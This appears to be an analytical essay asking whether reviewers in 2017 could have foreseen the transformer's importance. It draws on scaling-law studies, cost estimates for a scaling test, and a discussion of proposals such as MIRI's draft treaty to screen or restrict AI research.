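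A careful reviewer could not have concluded that the saving would grow with scale, or that a large enough transformer would learn tasks nobody had trained it for. Vaswani and colleagues had not trained a model on ordinary text, and their biggest model scored only 0.6 BLEU above the base model on the development set. The evidence did not even establish that self-attention was responsible for the result, because they had also changed the training methods.

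A reviewer who read more widely could have concluded more. In January, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) had shown that models which predict text could perform better with an enormous number of parameters. In April, OpenAI had shown that a network trained only to predict characters learned to recognise sentiment.

Their method was the mixture of experts. A layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each word. The layer's output is

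y = Σ_i G(x)_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)_i is the weight it gets. The weight is zero for every expert the gating network didn't pick, so the model can skip those experts. This lets the number of parameters grow with hardly any extra arithmetic per word. The gating network tends to keep picking the same few experts, which then learn faster and get picked even more, so Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use.

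"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" describes models with mixture-of-experts layers between LSTM layers and up to 137 billion parameters, over 600 times as many as the big transformer. On a public data set of about 830 million words, the largest low-compute model had 24% lower perplexity than a model that used the same amount of computation but had only four experts. On 100 billion words of news from Google's internal collection, the best model had 39% lower perplexity than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. Extra capacity helped more when there was more text. The stated goal was to train "a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus".

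By June 2017 a reviewer could have read that very large models are better at predicting text, that learning to predict text teaches a network things nobody labelled, and that the transformer avoids the LSTM's main speed problem. Together these results suggested that a large transformer trained to predict text would work well, which turned out to be right. But each result came from a different network trained on different data, and nobody had yet trained such a model. The reviewer could have recommended the experiment with some confidence, but could not have predicted its result.

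### December 2017: predictable scaling

Six months later, the translation result was much better supported. One of the conference reviewers of "Attention Is All You Need" had reimplemented the model, and DeepL had treated the model's German score as the record to beat. There was also an important new study of the effects of larger models and more data.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, came from the Chinese company Baidu and used about 50 years of GPU time. They took good existing networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces of increasing size, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each piece. Over a wide middle range, the error followed a power law:

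error = α × m^(−β)

Here m is the amount of training data, α sets the height of the curve and β sets how steeply it falls. Theory had predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were much lower.

| Task | Network | β |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | 0.128 |
| Predicting words | LSTM | 0.066 |
| Predicting words | recurrent highway network | 0.070 |
| Predicting characters | recurrent highway network | 0.094 |
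| Classifying images | convolutional network | 0.309 |
| Recognising speech | Deep Speech 2 (mostly LSTM) | 0.299 |
| Recognising speech | recurrent network with attention | 0.296 |

(A recurrent highway network does several layers of processing at each word before moving on to the next.)

This was good news for anyone who wanted to build bigger models, because they could forecast the benefit. The results for language were less encouraging. With a β of 0.066, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4%, and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much data. Halving the error in image classification takes about nine times as much data. The comparison is loose because the two tasks use different measures, but a reader could easily have concluded that language was the least promising area to scale up.

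The most important result here is that β changed little between networks. A four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one at every size, and the recurrent highway network had nearly the same slope as both. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper.

If that is true of all architectures, the saving from a new one is a fixed multiple. When two designs have the same β, the old one needs

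(α_old / α_new)^(1/β)

times as much data to match the new one, and m doesn't appear in the formula. A design with 5% lower loss would be worth 2.2 times as much data, whether the training set had a million words or a trillion. If the new design has a steeper slope, the ratio grows with m instead.

A well-read reviewer in December 2017 would therefore have had good reason to expect the transformer's saving to stay close to what the paper had reported. Hestness and colleagues even concluded that researchers should be able to compare architectures on small data sets and then scale up the best one. They warned that the small set has to be large enough to reach the power-law range, but didn't say how to tell when it is.

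The reviewer should have been more careful, because the study didn't include a transformer. Its text networks were all recurrent, and so were its speech networks, apart from a few convolutional layers. The study showed that several kinds of recurrent network share a slope, which is weak evidence about a network without recurrence.

The choice of text also made a difference in slope harder to see. Baidu trained its word models on the Billion Word data set, which consists of news sentences in random order, so words from earlier sentences don't help predict the next one. OpenAI's scaling study later found that the transformer's advantage comes mostly from its use of distant words. If Baidu had added a transformer to this experiment, it might still have found the same slope.

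Hestness and colleagues also measured error against the amount of training data, but a laboratory's costs depend mostly on compute. The best model size grew as m^0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and m^0.78 for the four-layer one, where m is the amount of training data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, ten times as much data needs 49 times the compute for the shallower network and 60 times for the deeper one. The reviewer could have worked out from these published numbers that the compute gap between the two widens slightly with scale, even though their learning curves are parallel.

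The mixture-of-experts paper also supported the opposite conclusion, since the advantage it reported had grown with the amount of text. Hestness and colleagues had "yet to find" anything that changed the slope, but they did not claim to have proved that it can't change. They wrote that the potential gains in language modelling would be immense if someone found a way to change it.

At the end of 2017, the best-supported conclusion was that the transformer's advantage in translation was real and that larger transformers trained on more data would keep improving at a measurable rate. There wasn't enough evidence to say whether the transformer reduced the compute needed by a fixed factor or by one that grew with scale. The question is still partly open, because Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of translation that found different architectures improved with scale at similar rates. A fixed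 factor may have been about right for translation, the task in the paper's main results, but wrong for predicting long texts.

### Late 2018: GPT-1 and BERT

GPT-1 and BERT should have changed the reviewer's mind about how general the transformer was. After pretraining, nearly the same network set records on sentence comparison, question answering and several other kinds of test. The reviewer could now conclude that pretrained transformers would probably become the standard starting point for most software that understands language, and that larger ones did better even on tasks with few labelled examples.

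It was less clear how much of this was due to the transformer. In OpenAI's own comparison, pretraining had contributed more to GPT-1's scores than the transformer had. Google's RNMT+, a recurrent network, had also just overtaken the transformer in translation. A cautious reviewer would have concluded that pretraining was the bigger advance and that the transformer was the best available network for it.

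A careful reviewer could not have concluded that fine-tuning would soon be unnecessary. GPT-1's results without fine-tuning suggested this was possible, but they were weak, and BERT had made fine-tuning look better. Nobody had trained a language model of this kind at more than two or three sizes, so a forecast for one a thousand times larger would have been a guess.

### Mid-2020: scaling laws and GPT-3

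By mid-2020, OpenAI's scaling study and GPT-3 had provided a trend over many sizes of transformer and evidence that lower loss came with new abilities. A reviewer could now reasonably call the transformer one of the most important advances in AI so far and expect much more from larger transformers.

A careful reviewer still could not have said how much compute the transformer saved at different scales, because no one had calculated it. The curves predicted loss, but not which abilities would appear at which size. It would also have been wrong to conclude that only a transformer could do this, given how well the best recurrent networks of 2025 predict text.

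By mid-2020 the design had been public for three years, so anyone who wanted to limit its spread would have had to act on the evidence available in June 2017.

### Three simple rules

Perhaps a screener could use a few rules, rather than a full forecast, to pick out papers for a closer look. Three plausible criteria are that the idea reduces training compute by at least a certain factor, works on more than one kind of task, and removes an obstacle to using more compute. The table applies these criteria to the transformer paper and two others from the first half of 2017. Savings are relative to GNMT, Google's recurrent translator, and are based on the compute estimates in the transformer paper.

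| | Transformer | ConvS2S | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, German | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Saving, French | 6.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Saving, predicting text | not tested | not tested | 8 to 17 |
| Kinds of task | translation, parsing | translation, summarising | predicting text, translation |
| Obstacle removed | reading in order | reading in order | using every parameter for every word |

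The range for the mixture of experts comes from two ways of counting computation. The mixture-of-experts model that needed the least computation beat the best earlier result with 6% of the operations per word, or about 17 times fewer, after the same number of passes through the data. But that count leaves out the word vectors and the final prediction step. Measured in GPU-hours, the reduction was about eightfold.

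Generality doesn't distinguish the three. Gehring and colleagues trained a small ConvS2S model in one night on one GPU to shorten sentences, and it came close to the best specialised systems. The transformer counts as general only because of the parsing test, which the conference version of the paper left out.

All three papers also removed an obstacle to using more compute. ConvS2S removed the same obstacle as the transformer did, a month earlier. Its short context was a new limit, but a screener applying a simple rule would probably have accepted that limit.

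The compute rule does better, but the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of two flags all three papers, and a threshold of five flags only the transformer and the mixture of experts. A threshold of ten excludes the transformer, which achieved savings that large only against ensembles.

Two of the three papers mattered a great deal. ConvS2S is the clear false alarm, because translation researchers largely moved to the transformer within about a year. The mixture of experts is harder to classify, because a screener who checked in 2019 would have counted it as a false alarm too. But Google soon used it in its largest transformers, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, depends on it. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute that large models need by a factor of about seven.

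The perfect score from requiring all three rules with a threshold of five is weak evidence that they work, because the threshold was chosen after the outcomes were known and all three papers are famous. A fair test would need hundreds of ordinary papers. A screen that wrongly flagged only 2% of submissions to a conference the size of NIPS in 2014 would raise more than 30 false alarms to find perhaps one important paper.

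### The reviewer inside Google

An outside reviewer had the paper and, a week later, the code. Someone senior at Google could also have ordered new experiments. The company had far more chips than any university and had already trained LSTMs on a collection of 100 billion words. The obvious test was to train LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on ordinary text and see whether the performance gap grew with size.

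A rough cost is easy to estimate. Suppose the test used four training budgets, from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs in tenfold steps. Shazeer and colleagues' ordinary LSTMs ran at about a quarter of their GPUs' top speed, and Google's 2018 comparison suggests that transformers did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second. That comes to about 2.4 trillion operations per second for the LSTM and 4.8 trillion for the transformer on the P100 chips that Vaswani and colleagues used. The assumed price is $2 per GPU-hour, roughly in line with cloud prices at the end of 2017.

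| Part of the test | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one run per budget | 640 | $1,300 |
| LSTM, one run per budget | 1,290 | $2,600 |
| Both designs, ten runs per budget | 19,300 | $39,000 |
| The same, with a fifth budget of 10^20 | 193,000 | $390,000 |

Ten runs per budget is a more realistic plan than one, because both designs need tuning and the early transformer often failed to train with the wrong settings. The $39,000 version would have taken less than two weeks on 64 GPUs and used about 1.4 times as many GPU-hours as training a single French GNMT model. The researchers' salaries would probably have cost more than the GPUs.

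If the trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured hold over this range, the transformer would have matched the LSTM with the smallest compute budget using about 7 times less compute, and the one with the largest budget using about 40 times less. That would have been strong evidence that the transformer didn't reduce compute by the same factor at every budget, two and a half years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. The comparison wouldn't have shown that a model could learn tasks from its prompt, since that ability was barely visible even in GPT-1.

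This test needed running text, such as books or web pages. Google's collection of 100 billion words would have been an easy but wrong choice because, like the public data set that Baidu used, it consisted of single sentences in random order. Using it would have hidden most of the transformer's advantage.

Outsiders were less disadvantaged than this comparison suggests. A university group with eight P100s could have done one run per budget in ten days, although tuning everything properly would have taken over three months. Baidu's scaling study used more than 20 times as many GPU-hours as the $39,000 test needed, and adding a transformer would have taken a small fraction of those hours. Lack of money didn't stop people from running the test, but there is no sign that anyone inside or outside Google asked in 2017 whether the gap would grow.

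### Who wants to screen research now

People are still trying to make the same judgement about new papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including through a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic. One researcher told the newspaper they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

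DeepMind's reason for holding back research was mostly to protect its lead over competitors. A reviewer screening papers for commercial value in 2017 might also have held back the transformer paper, simply because it improved Google Translate. That decision would have been sound, but for a minor reason, since Google Translate was worth far less than what the transformer later made possible.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has a more ambitious proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

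Article VIII of the draft also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. An international office would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning countries could not fund, teach or publish it. Article IX would require each country to set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. It would also let the international office interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they are employed and place auditors in some organisations.

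Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would fail without this. They assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOPs to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. They also worry about sudden jumps such as the transformer, which they credit with about two years of progress at once.

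It is also unclear whether their own draft would have covered the transformer. Article VIII exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities, and in June 2017 the transformer was a translation system. The big model used less than 1/400 of the compute at which monitoring starts, and GPT-1 and BERT would have been below that level too. Google's T5 would have crossed it in October 2019, more than two years after the paper.

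The exemption would cause less trouble today, because most people who design new architectures now say openly that they are for general language models. The draft also partly addresses the difficulty of predicting which designs will matter. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, possibly from a fixed list, which would keep a new design out of larger runs even if nobody had recognised its importance. This works only above 10^22 FLOPs, and it blocks harmless improvements along with dangerous ones.

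### The case for screening and the case against

The best argument for screening is that publication can't be undone. A delay of a few months does little harm to most papers, while the transformer was available to everyone from the first day. The cost estimate above also suggests that a screener wouldn't have to rely on judgement alone, but could use a low bar to pick out a few dozen papers and then test each paper's model at several sizes, for tens of thousands of dollars per paper. In 2017, those tests would have had a fair chance of revealing the most important thing about the transformer.

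Sanderson and colleagues argue, more mildly, that restrictions on chips can't stop improvements that work equally well at every scale, so governments should also try to understand, anticipate and perhaps guide research on algorithms. But they classify the transformer as an idea that helps mainly when there is a lot of compute, and limits on chips work best against ideas of that kind. Gundlach and colleagues similarly think that limits on compute would make such ideas harder to discover as well as to use. If they are right, a treaty that capped compute would achieve part of what Article VIII is meant to do, and the case for restricting papers too would be weaker.

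Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea could make small models worse and still help large ones, and no small test would find that. The screeners would also have needed to know what to look for, but the most thorough scaling study of 2017 had just reported that small tests were enough and that the slopes of scaling curves hardly changed.

Secrecy would have removed much of the evidence that researchers later used to correct such mistakes. Amazon, Charles University and several other groups worked out what the transformer could and couldn't do because they had the paper and the code. A ban on publication also might not have delayed the idea for long. Most of its parts had already been published, so another laboratory would probably have combined them within a year or two.

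Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and admit that the limits might have to be fairly broad within AI and that small secret projects would be hard to detect. They think the restrictions are still justified because they believe the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower will find it hard to accept a system that punishes people for publishing mathematics, especially if most of the work it stops turns out to be harmless.

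Another problem is who learns the result. If a Google manager had run the $39,000 test in 2017, Google would probably have built a larger transformer several years earlier than it did. MIRI's draft has a similar problem. Researchers who accidentally make a restricted discovery would have to report it to the international office, which passes everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. The two governments best able to use the idea would then know that it works.
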